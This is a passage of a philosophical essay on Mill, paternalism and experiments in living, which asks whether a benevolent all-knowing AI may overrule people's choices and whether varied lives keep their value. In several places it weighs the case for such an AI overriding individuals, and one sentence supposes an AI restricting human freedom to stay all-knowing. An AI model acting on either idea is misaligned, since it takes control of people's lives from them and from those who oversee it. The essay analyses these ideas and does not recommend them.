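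According to Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, Quong accepts that a policy's benefits can outweigh the wrong he objects to, so his objection does not rule out all paternalism. The objection is also harder to sustain if the AI's judgment really is better. Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, asks what could be objectionable about believing that someone will choose badly if the belief is true and supported by evidence, as an all-knowing AI's beliefs would be.

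Turner argues that equal moral status never meant equal ability, so the AI does not deny Nora's status by noticing that she makes mistakes. He also points out that making a mistake is different from lacking an ability, since a good pianist who hits a wrong note can still play the piano.

Turner thinks paternalism can damage a person's social status, which depends on what other people think of them. This is one reason he prefers general laws to individual treatment, since a seat-belt law singles nobody out. An all-knowing AI would tailor its interventions to each person. If it directed the lazy brother and left his sister free, the neighbours would think less of him. That would harm him, but the AI would already have counted the harm when it worked out G.

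Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is wrong, because it implies that the other person can't judge well. Acting on that belief can be insulting even when it is true, just as a pupil can feel insulted when a teacher reads out their low mark to the whole class. But it is not much of an insult for an all-knowing AI to imply that someone knows less than it does, because everyone does.

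Shiffrin's objection holds up better than Quong's against an AI that really does know better, because part of it is about whose decision it is. Suppose a concert pianist pushed an amateur off her own piano stool because he played better. She could agree that he was better and still be indignant, because it was her piano and her evening. Feinberg says something close to this about a person's life. Unless people have a claim of this kind to the decision, the charge that the AI disrespects them is much weaker.

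### A weight or a ban

Individuality gives the AI a reason not to overrule people, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that reason, because exercising one's faculties and being the author of one's life are goods like any others in a person's life. In *Paternalism* (an earlier paper with the same title as his encyclopedia entry), Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice. He thinks the argument from utility can establish only a presumption against interference.

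Mill could try to justify a ban on overruling people by ranking free choice above every other good. But den Hartogh asks why people's interest in shaping their lives should always matter more than their interest in having a life to shape. Even that ranking would not justify a ban, because some choices, such as selling oneself into slavery, destroy the power to choose. An AI that valued only free choice would therefore still overrule people sometimes.

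Choice carries a lot of weight when people choose a career, a marriage or a religion, and very little when they choose breakfast. An AI that accepted Mill's account of individuality would therefore leave people alone in most of the decisions that shape a life, but might manage many of the small ones, as long as it kept track of how many it had taken over. Mill wanted to protect the small ones too. To protect them from an AI that makes no mistakes, he would need something like Feinberg's right, or an objection to domination, meaning the AI's having the power to overrule people at all. But Mill had promised to do without rights that, like Feinberg's, do not depend on utility.

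## How different ways of living produce knowledge for everyone

Developing one's faculties and being the author of one's life benefit the person who chooses. Mill did not expect these benefits to convince people who had no wish to choose, so in the third chapter of *On Liberty* he suggests that if they let others live in unusual ways, they "might possibly learn something from them". An AI that judged a choice only by what it does for the chooser would leave out this benefit, which goes mainly to onlookers.

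### From one household to a custom

Suppose that where Ruth lives, a widow either stays in her own house or moves in with a daughter. Ruth, a seventy-year-old widow, sells her house and buys a large one with three friends. The neighbours think it odd, but they watch how it goes over the next five years. The four women eat together, one nurses another through a broken hip, and they quarrel constantly about the kitchen. Other widows compare this with living alone. Some copy the arrangement, some copy it but add a second kitchen, and some decide they couldn't stand it. If enough of them copy it, banks will start lending to groups of friends, builders will design houses for them, and in thirty years the arrangement will seem ordinary.

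Mill describes the beginning and end of this process. He wants people to be free to test different ways of life in practice, so that it becomes clear in time which are "fit to be converted into customs". He says only one thing about the middle, that seeing how another person differs from us is generally what first makes us notice the faults of our own type, or the chance to combine the advantages of both. The second kitchen combines advantages in this way.

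Customs can improve in this way even if most experiments fail. Mill concedes that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them. But nobody can tell in advance who those few are. Mill values liberty partly because it gives a society as many possible "independent centres of improvement" as it has people.

Mill's historical evidence is weak. He argues that Europe progressed because its nations took different paths and eventually accepted what was good in one another's, while China taught everyone the same maxims and stood still for thousands of years. But the Chinese invented printing and paper money during that time, and two cases would prove little even if he were right about both.

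Onlookers can also learn the wrong lesson. People hide their failures, so others overestimate how often they succeed. Ruth may simply have been lucky in her friends. A man who loves solitude can learn very little from her happiness about whether he should share a house.

### When the argument stops applying

Mill himself limits this argument. He writes that diversity of opinion is good only "until mankind are much more capable" of seeing every side of a question than they were in his day, and he then applies the same point to how people live.

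Mill's word "until" means that the argument for variety holds only for a time. Variety is useful because most of what people take for truth is only half of it, and it becomes less useful as they find the other half. Mill sets no such limit on his argument that faculties grow only through use, which applies however much everybody already knows. The argument about experiments is closer to the argument from ignorance, but that argument concerns what outsiders don't know about one person's good, while this one concerns what nobody knows yet, including the person who tries the new life.

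Mill presumably thought it would be a long time before mankind could recognise all sides of the truth. An all-knowing AI might make this possible as soon as it was switched on. Mill's wording leaves some room for doubt, because it refers to what mankind can recognise, and people who simply took the AI's word about how to grow old would have the right answer without seeing all sides of it. Variety might therefore be worth keeping as an aid to understanding, though it would no longer be a means of discovery.

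### Mill's upbringing as a test

Philosophers disagree about what an experiment in living should test. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) takes it to test a conception of the good, meaning a view about what makes a life worth living. Her main example is Mill's own life, as Eric Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*.

James Mill raised his son, John Stuart Mill, as a Benthamite, using praise and blame to teach him to take pleasure in whatever benefits society. This seemed to work, and from the age of fifteen the son's aim in life was to reform the world. But in his *Autobiography* (1873), he recounts that in the autumn of 1826, in a low mood, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once. He realised that he would not, and for months afterwards he worked only out of habit.

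Mill blamed his training, which had taught him to analyse everything and so had worn away the artificial link between his pleasures and the public good. He still believed that caring about others makes people happy, but knowing this "did not give me the feeling". He began to recover when a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel moved him to tears, and reading Wordsworth in 1828 also helped. He concluded that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, and that feelings need cultivating as much as the intellect.

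Anderson reads Mill's life as evidence against Bentham's conception of the good, because Mill had lived by it and fell into a crisis that it could neither explain nor cure. The view he later adopted did both. She thinks a conception of the good must give people an understanding of themselves that they find compelling and that helps them out of their trouble, so an experiment like Mill's is a treatment as well as a search for knowledge.

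This test has obvious faults. It involved one man with a very strange education, and people become depressed for many reasons. It is also unclear what the result refuted. Mill says he never wavered in his belief that happiness is the test of all rules of conduct, so at most he rejected Bentham's account of what happiness consists in and how to pursue it. He may only have shown that his father taught him badly. Still, Ruth's neighbours also have only one household to learn from, and they would be foolish to ignore it.

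### Experiments that never finish

Ryan Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living*, treats the experiments as a continuing process that a whole society carries out. People with different values keep trying new ways of living together and find out which rules are fair as well as what is good. Ruth and her friends are testing a view of old age, and also rules about who pays for the roof and who does the nursing.

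Muldoon also uses experiments in living to justify institutions. Many liberals hold that a political arrangement is justified if citizens share reasons for accepting it. Muldoon would rather base the justification on citizens' ability to reject the consensus and try something else. Marriage, for example, is better justified in a country where people can live otherwise and most still marry. He even reads Mill as holding that a society's arrangements are better justified when fewer people share the same conception of the good.

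Schliesser points out that Anderson's account is personal and Muldoon's is collective. The two accounts also differ about when the experimenting might end. On Anderson's, one life can settle something for the person who lives it. Muldoon wants a "permanent competition of perspectives", which is hard to reconcile with Mill's "until", since that word implies an end. On both accounts, an AI that knew every outcome would end discovery. On Muldoon's, institutions would also lose some of their justification if the AI stopped people from trying alternatives, even bad ones.

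Schliesser finds an early version of the collective experiment at New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed, schooled and disciplined his workers according to his own principles, and said the results proved those principles right for people everywhere. He wanted to apply them to the whole nation from the top down. The village was very profitable, but Owen did not share the data behind his claims. Schliesser suggests that *On Liberty* is partly an attack on this way of thinking.

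New Lanark and Mill's childhood are awkward examples for the view that the need for experiments justifies liberty, because in each one man experimented on other people. If knowledge were all that mattered, a government could assign people to ways of life at random, as doctors in a trial assign patients to treatments, and might learn more than it would by watching volunteers. Mill can reply that a planner tests only what he has thought of, and that people living under orders don't show how a life goes when somebody chooses it. This is a good reply to Owen, but it means the argument from discovery supports liberty only as long as free people discover more than a planner would.

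### What one trial is worth

A simple model shows why a society might gain from experiments that none of its members would want to try. Suppose the usual way of life is worth 60 to everyone. A new way of life would be worth 100 with probability 0.2 and 40 otherwise, and nobody can tell which without trying it. Its expected value to the first person who tries it is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52. That is 8 less than the usual way of life, so someone who cares only about her own prospects will not go first.

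People who come later can wait for the result. They keep the usual life and lose nothing if the trial fails, and each of them switches and gains 40 if it succeeds. Because a trial succeeds one time in five, each follower's expected gain is 8. With *n* followers, society's expected gain from one trial is therefore 8*n* − 8, where the 8 subtracted is the pioneer's expected loss. The total is zero with one follower and 792 with a hundred.

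Since a follower can expect to gain 8 and a pioneer to lose 8, everybody would rather somebody else went first. Some people will go first anyway because they overrate their chances, enjoy novelty, or find that the usual life suits them badly. A woman who gets only 45 from the usual life can expect to gain 7 by trying the new one. This may be why eccentrics do so much of the experimenting, and it means that a society that tolerates them gets its information with little sacrifice.

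If an AI already knew how the new life would turn out and told everyone, nobody would try a life worth 40, and everyone would immediately adopt one worth 100, including the person who would have gone first.

| Followers | Expected gain from one trial | Expected gain if the AI tells everyone the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 100 | 792 | 808 |

The AI is better by 16 in every row because it spares the pioneer the expected loss from a trial, an 80% chance of ending up 20 worse off. Once people can ask the AI, a trial has no value as information.

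The model assumes that one trial is enough to show whether the new life is better, and that the new life would be worth the same to everyone. If the new life suited only one onlooker in ten, a trial would need ten onlookers instead of one to break even. That would strengthen the case for the AI, which could also tell each person whether the new life would suit them.

An AI that knew a lot but not everything could leave people worse off than no AI at all. Suppose it knows the odds that a new way of living will turn out well, but not the result, and each person asks it which life would be better for them. It correctly recommends the usual life, which is worth 60, over the new one, which is worth 52 on average. If everyone takes this advice, nobody finds out whether the new life is worth 100. Without the AI, some optimist would have misjudged the odds and tried it. Advice that is right for each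 person can therefore leave everyone worse off, unless the AI also considers what others would learn from the trial and finds a way to make it worthwhile for the person who goes first.

### Who pays when an experiment fails

Mill says that people should be free to act on their opinions at their own risk. He needs this condition because his principle allows interference when their actions harm others. But in the model, this means the pioneer bears the whole loss while most of the gain goes to people who waited.

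Other people's reactions can make an experiment in living go worse for the person trying it. In *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, Swan (2007) asks what people may do when they think someone's way of life has gone wrong. He imagines a man, John, who openly takes up a practice that most of his small town considers immoral. On Mill's principles, the townspeople may not gather outside John's house to bang pots and shout, or agree to shun him until he gives up the practice. They may argue with him, and each of them may avoid him and advise friends to do the same. For Mill, whatever John suffers from this is a natural consequence of his conduct, not a punishment.

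Swan objects that if everyone in town separately decides to avoid John, he may end up as isolated as if they had agreed to do it. He concludes that Mill's test must be whether people respect John's individuality in how they react to him, not whether their reactions in fact damage it. This test rules out deceiving or manipulating him but allows much that he would find painful. Mill's followers would then have to tolerate more social pressure than most of them would like.

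Swan does not propose a way to share the losses, but his example shows that the model's expected loss of 8 is probably too low. If the neighbours' contempt leaves a failed pioneer another 10 worse off, the expected loss from a trial doubles to 16. If they shun her from the first day, before the outcome is known, it is 18. Society still gains if there are enough followers, but fewer people will be willing to go first. Without the neighbours' contempt, a fund that paid 10 to everyone whose experiment failed would bring a pioneer's prospects back up to 60, at an expected cost of 8 per trial. Two followers would gain twice that. Such a fund would be hard to run, since most people whose lives go badly could claim to have been experimenting.

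The end of experimenting would also have a benefit, because a failed experiment in living takes years of somebody's life. If Ruth's household breaks up, she may lose her house and three friends, and it is hard to start again at seventy-five. An AI that could tell her in advance that the household would fail would spare her that, and her neighbours would learn as much from the prediction as from the failure.

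### Hearing about results too early

People have to hear about an experiment before they can copy it, but telling everyone every result at once may not be best. In computer simulations of a scientific community, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found that, in some circumstances, the community as a whole was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results. It also took longer to reach the right conclusion.

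Early results can mislead, and if everyone in a group reacts to them at once, the group may stop experimenting. Suppose a new way of living really is better, but anyone in a town who tries it has a 30% chance of a bad first year. If one person tries it and a bad year puts everyone else off for good, the town has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If five people try it without hearing how the others are doing, and the town later goes by the majority of their results, that chance falls to about 16%, but four more people have to risk a bad year.

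The variety has to end eventually, or nobody will benefit from what the group has learned. Zollman's later work calls the ideal *transient diversity*, which lasts long enough to keep people from dropping a good option too soon but not so long that they never settle on one. Other modellers have found that the benefit of withholding information from people depends heavily on a model's settings, while the benefit of temporary variety is much more dependable. This fits Mill's "until" better than it fits Muldoon's permanent competition. But Zollman's scientists are all looking for the same right answer, and people who need different ways of living may have good reason never to agree on one.

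### Whether AI makes people more alike now

Mill complained that the English increasingly "read the same things, listen to the same things, see the same things". More than a billion people now use AI, most of whom rely on a few systems.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a large language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the stories were more like one another than stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI while the range of stories shrinks. Ruth's neighbours face a similar dilemma when each does better by letting someone else go first.

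Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, looked at which kind of help causes the problem. Native and non-native English speakers made up metaphors without AI, with an AI that suggested metaphors, or with an AI that only helped them explain their own. Dong and Yakura then measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic. A higher number means the metaphors were more alike.

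| Writers | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI helps explain the writer's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When the AI supplied the ideas, everyone's metaphors became more alike, and the extra variety of the non-native speakers was no longer detectable. Most of the variety remained when people supplied the ideas, although their explanations became more similar in style. This resembles the Turkish mathematics trial, in which students learned less when a chatbot gave them answers, but not when it gave them hints. Independent raters preferred the metaphors of people who had taken the AI's ideas, so writers have a reason to use AI in the way that reduces variety.

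Dong and Yakura also had language models impersonate each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Even the best of these simulated groups reached only about 75% of the variety of the people who wrote without AI. Current systems are evidently far from being able to replace a varied population by simulating one.

People who consult different chatbots may still get similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. A single model's answers to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Many models compared time to a river when asked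 for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that comparing these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests exaggerates the effect. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, so they will score as fairly similar whatever they say. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored that high two or three times as often, so the shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity. Newer models still chose the river in about 80% of answers, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the paper tested, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

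Schaeffer and colleagues leave it open whether the hivemind is real, partly because Jiang and colleagues never collected answers from people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Wenger and Kenett that did. On standard creativity tests, the models' answers were substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for how the answers were laid out. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result from 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional essay by a person contributed more new ideas than one by GPT-4. Language models are probably less varied than people, but it is uncertain by how much.

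Mill was concerned with how people live, and there is much less evidence about that. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found, across 30 decision tasks, that an ordinary chat with an AI on average brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, even though the AI tended to flatter people and agree with them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. Both experiments studied brief conversations about single decisions, so they are weak evidence about careers and marriages.

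Science is the closest thing to an organised system of experiments that others watch and copy. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) summarises a study by Hao and colleagues of papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another. Again, individual gains came with a narrowing across the group, although most of the period studied came before chatbots, and ambitious scientists may simply have been quicker to take up AI.

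More recent work on whether AI narrows science is mixed. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that in most fields the five most popular topics account for about 20 percentage points more of the work that uses AI than of other work. This may only mean that AI methods suit few topics so far. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI research agents produce 219,655 ideas and found them more concentrated than papers by people in the same areas, and closer to the literature the agents started from. But *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers from before and after language models arrived and finds that nearly every discipline has stayed as varied as it was. Computer science has become less varied, but the decline began long before 2022 and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021.

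AI narrows the range of people's ideas when it supplies the ideas, at least in writing experiments. Nobody has shown that it has made people's lives more alike. It also isn't clear that it has narrowed science as a whole, though AI systems that choose their own research topics might well do so.

### Advice made to measure

Ideas become more alike when many people take them from the same source, and an AI need not advise everyone in the same way. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examine the difference with a mathematical model of writing style. Each writer has a preferred style *r* and feels some pull towards the style *q* of an AI that everyone shares. If the strength of the pull is λ, a number between 0 and 1, the writer ends up with a mixture of the two styles:

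(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

Suppose a share λ of what each of two writers produces comes from the AI, and this part is identical for both. The difference between them then shrinks to (1 − λ) times what it was. If λ is 0.8, a fifth of the difference is left.

If each writer has a personal AI that adapts to them, their styles can stay different indefinitely, but AIs that also learn from the whole population can still make their styles converge. Thejaswi and colleagues also find that writers may conform more than is good for the group, because none of them considers the value of their own distinctiveness to others. A pioneer who counts only her own expected loss of 8 likewise ignores the value to others.

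The model is about style, and its writers are imaginary. But an all-knowing AI would have no single *q* to pull people towards. It would tell Ruth to share a house and the man who loves solitude to live alone, because different lives suit them. Such advice might well produce more variety than Victorian custom did.

AI's effect on variety may also change as AI improves. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats the narrowing of research topics as evidence about current tools, and suggests that more capable systems might make up for it by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to stay with familiar subjects, while highly capable AI encourages them to explore. Today's chatbots are therefore a poor guide to how an all-knowing AI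 would affect variety.

Under such an AI, how much people's lives varied would depend on how much people differ. If nine in ten widows would be happiest sharing a house, an AI that gave perfect advice would tell nine in ten to share one. Ruth's street might still contain a commune, a hermit and several ordinary marriages. Her neighbours could watch them out of interest, but they would not need to do so to learn which life would be best for themselves, because the AI could already have told them.

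## What varied lives would still provide if an AI knew every result

Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), that "there would be little case for liberty" if we could know everything that affects our present wishes and our future wants. He defended freedom because everyone, including the wisest, is ignorant. Like Mill's argument about experiments, his relies mainly on the benefit to other people, so a freedom that only one person in a million will use may matter more to society than one that everybody uses.

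Hayek adds that individual liberty would in turn make complete foresight impossible. If so, an all-knowing AI could not exist among free people, and an AI with the goal of remaining all-knowing would have a reason to restrict their freedom. But free people can be predictable, since foreseeing a choice doesn't interfere with it.

People's liberty limits what the AI can tell them about their own choices more than it limits what the AI can know. Suppose a contrary man drives to work whenever the AI announces that he will take the train, and takes the train whenever it announces that he will drive. The AI can't truthfully announce which he will do, but it can still know, because it knows how he would react to each announcement and whether it will make one. It can also truthfully tell him facts that don't depend on his choice, such as that the train will be late.

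In a post for Econlib (2017), the economist David Henderson objected that Hayek had badly overstated his case, because a government that knew all our present and future desires still might not give us what we wanted. This is a good objection to trusting governments, and it shows that Hayek needed to assume good will as well as knowledge, both of which the AI discussed here is assumed to have.

Hayek is right about discovery, then, because people could ask the AI instead of experimenting. But he wrote "if we could know", and an omniscient machine wouldn't make people omniscient. They might have the AI's answer without understanding it, or without knowing what the life it recommends is like. People also benefit from one another's differences in ways that don't involve answering a question.

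### Knowing the answer and understanding it

Mill asked whether having nothing new left to do would be a reason for people to forget why they do the old things, and to do them "like cattle, not like human beings". He thought that even the best beliefs and practices tend to become mechanical unless original people keep appearing and remind others of the reasons for them.

Suppose the AI tells everyone in Ruth's town that most widows do best in a shared house with two kitchens. Thirty years later, nearly all the town's widows live that way, and few could say what the second kitchen is for. Forgetting the reason for a human custom is dangerous because people can't tell when the reason no longer applies. Here the AI would tell them, so the only remaining loss would be that they lived sensibly without knowing why.

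Mathematicians now face a similar problem. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026). The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solves a famous problem, other mathematicians discuss and simplify the solution for years, ideally until a student can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers too fast for anyone to do this work, and that without it the ideas "would never become fully alive".

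Mathematics is a good test of Mill's worry, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person understands it. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, imagines an AI settling a question that has bothered him for years. He would regard the work as unfinished if he still couldn't see what made the answer true, but he adds that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof explains nothing to him.

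The mathematician Timothy Gowers refused to sign, partly because many of his colleagues care more about solving problems than about understanding, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds of mathematician. But *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) also illustrates the medallists' point well. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He went on to find that taking differences of *n*th powers *n* times always gives the constant *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). He never got near a proof, but when he later had lessons on difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

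That is one man's childhood memory, which Gowers warns he has partly reconstructed. It also supports Mill's argument about faculties more than the case for variety, since the boy learned by working on the problem himself. Variety would help only if people understood their own way of life better because others live differently.

They probably do, but the AI could teach them instead. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people can study an AI's proof and generalise from it if the AI gives them one they can read, rather than just a yes or no. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay weak at everything else. There is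 some basis for assuming this for now, since Idrissi finds that the models he uses explain mathematics badly, spending several paragraphs on elementary details and hiding the key point in a turn of phrase. But an all-knowing AI would know which explanation would work for each student.

People may not need to understand everything. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Ruth's neighbours could likewise try to understand friendship and take the AI's word about pensions.

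Mill comes close to conceding that a teacher could replace real opponents. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, he regrets that once everybody accepts a truth, people lose the benefit of defending it against opponents. He would like teachers to find a substitute that makes the difficulties just as vivid. An AI could argue for solitude as well as any hermit. But a lesson can't reach someone who never asks for it, whereas a hermit across the street is hard to ignore. This gives people some reason to want him there, though not a strong one.

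### Lives that people must live to know

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people can't know the value of some choices until they have made them. Her main example is having a first child. People usually imagine what it would be like, decide how good or bad that would be, and compare it with staying childless. This roughly follows decision theory, in which a person gives each outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total.

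Paul thinks the first step is impossible. She compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has lived in a black-and-white room all her life and knows all the science of colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul argues that a prospective parent can't know what having her own child is like either, so she has no value to put into the calculation. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, on the basis of what they think it would be like. Parenthood may also change what a person cares about, so she may choose on the basis of preferences she won't have as a parent.

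Suppose Nora asks the AI whether to have a child, and it tells her that she would be much happier with one. Paul considers a similar case, in which a perfect duplicate of you has a child first and reports back. Paul thinks the report probably wouldn't be enough for you to know what having a child is like. But if the duplicate told you how to value the experience, you could make the decision in the ordinary way. Paul sets the case aside as science fiction, but an all-knowing AI could give the same advice. On Paul's account, then, the AI could solve Nora's decision problem, though she still wouldn't know what motherhood is like.

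Some of Paul's critics think much less would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Paul replies that people who look because everyone else had a good experience aren't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that to choose authentically they must assign its value themselves. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly holds that a model can rank the paths open to someone but can't remove their first-person uncertainty about a future that may change what they value.

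Paul's reply concerns whether Nora's choice is her own, and it gives other people little reason to want her to choose differently from them. If nobody can learn what a life is like from a report, Ruth's neighbours can't learn what hers is like by listening to her. If they can learn it from a report, the AI can give them one. Either way, listening to Ruth gives them nothing that the AI couldn't.

They might learn more by staying with her. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman thinks that looking after a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like. A neighbour who is thinking of sharing a house might get similar evidence from a week in Ruth's, but only if somebody already lives that way. This is the strongest argument for variety as a source of experience, though a good enough simulation would weaken it.

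### Simulated lives

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this, built for people choosing between two options. Each person talked to AI-generated, older versions of themselves who had supposedly taken each option, and to another who had taken an alternative the system suggested. UCLA Anderson Review reports that nearly 200 adults aged 18 to 28 took part, mostly with dilemmas about education and careers. The conversations made them feel more connected to their future selves and led them to consider more options, although the researchers had kept the avatars from making suggestions. But an avatar can influence a decision even if it is nothing like the person who would have lived that life.

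*Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* proposes simulating how a particular person's life might unfold under different conditions, but accepts that this may prove impossible. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* describes a digital copy of a person that would change as parenthood would change them. The person could chat with the copy to get used to the parent they would become. On Paul's view, they would still only be getting a report from a duplicate. To know what motherhood was like, Nora would have to live through the simulated years herself, which would be an experiment in living carried out inside a computer.

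By assumption, the AI knows how each life would feel from the inside. If only experience can give that knowledge, something has to have the experience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI trying to understand people better might simulate human minds in such detail that the simulations were conscious and could suffer. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes describes a hypothetical simulated copy of a specific person that reacts to virtual hunger, weather and email just as the person would.

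To find out whether Ruth's household will fail, then, an AI might simulate Ruth living through all five years of it. If the simulated Ruth is conscious, she has already suffered the quarrels and, if the household breaks up, the loss of three friends. The experiment has still taken place, and the AI may also run more experiments than people would have tried themselves. If a million people each ask about ten careers, and the AI answers by running a conscious simulation of each, it will simulate ten million careers, including all the worst ones. Unlike Ruth, none of the simulated people volunteered, and a benevolent AI would presumably have to count their suffering too.

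Both premises of this argument are open to doubt. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer simulation of a person could be conscious, and an AI may be able to make predictions without a full simulation. Astronomers predict eclipses without modelling every rock on the moon, and an AI probably doesn't need a conscious Ruth to work out that four women will quarrel over one kitchen. Doing without a full simulation becomes less plausible as the prediction gets more detailed, and a full account of how five years would feel is about as detailed as a prediction can be. The thought experiment can stipulate that the AI knows, but anyone who hoped to build something close to such an AI would have to explain how it found out.

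### Making something new

The AI can report facts that were already true, such as that sharing a house suits most widows, but varied lives also produce new aims and new goods. Hayek writes that in a free society "men's goals are open". A few people take up a new aim, which may in time become most people's aim, and nobody can say what the next generation will find good or beautiful. Mill likewise credits original people with introducing good things that did not exist before.

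Suppose Ruth's household starts a Sunday supper at which each woman cooks something from one year of her life and talks about that year. Other households copy it, and eventually the town has a custom with a name and rules that people argue about. An all-knowing AI would have foreseen all this, but the town wouldn't have the custom unless people held the suppers.

For some creations, though, a complete prediction is as good as the creation itself. If the AI knows every note of the song Ruth's grandson will write next June, it can play the song tonight. It also knows the songs people would have written in lives they will never lead, and could publish the best of them. The grandson might feel robbed, but listeners would have more good songs than varied lives could have given them.

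A custom is different because it consists of people doing something. The AI could describe the suppers in advance, down to the recipes, but they wouldn't exist until people sat down to eat together. The same is true of friendships and team games.

An all-knowing AI's advice could also help to create people's tastes, whereas Hayek, in his sentence about omniscience, treats future wants as something to know and then satisfy. Suppose the town's children will love whichever of two kinds of music they grow up with, and will be equally happy either way. The AI knows this, but it can't know which music the children want, because they don't want either yet. Its knowledge gives it no reason to choose for them, and the town could let the children and their friends work it out without making anyone less happy. If one kind of music would make them much happier, the AI would have a reason to steer them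 towards it, and the fact that their tastes are still unformed would protect them much less.

Hayek also imagined a civilisation that comes to a standstill because people attempt only what they can already predict, and so never learn anything new. Under an all-knowing AI, a standstill would prevent people from developing new customs and tastes, even though there would be no knowledge left to gain.

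### Living among different people

Mill's remark that people who differ show one another the limits of their own type is partly about information. A man who has never thought of himself as impatient may notice it after a week with a brother-in-law who never hurries. The AI could have told him this and listed the occasions. He might accept it more readily from his brother-in-law's example than from being told, but the AI would know that too, and could presumably find a way to put it that he would accept. An all-knowing AI can replace this kind of contrast, as it can other forms of discovery, because it already knows what the person would learn.

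Mill also thinks that people are better company when they differ. As they develop in their own ways, he writes, human life becomes "rich, diversified, and animating", and each person's tie to the human race grows stronger because the race is "infinitely better worth belonging to". He wants readers to see that differences are good "even though not for the better". This argument doesn't depend on anyone learning anything. Most people enjoy dinner with three very different friends more than they would enjoy dinner with three copies of themselves, and that would still be true if an AI knew what everyone was going to say, as long as the guests didn't know.

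Company is also part of what the medallists want to protect. They worry about losing the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians. An all-knowing AI could teach number theory better than any professor, but its students wouldn't have a teacher who had once been stuck where they were.

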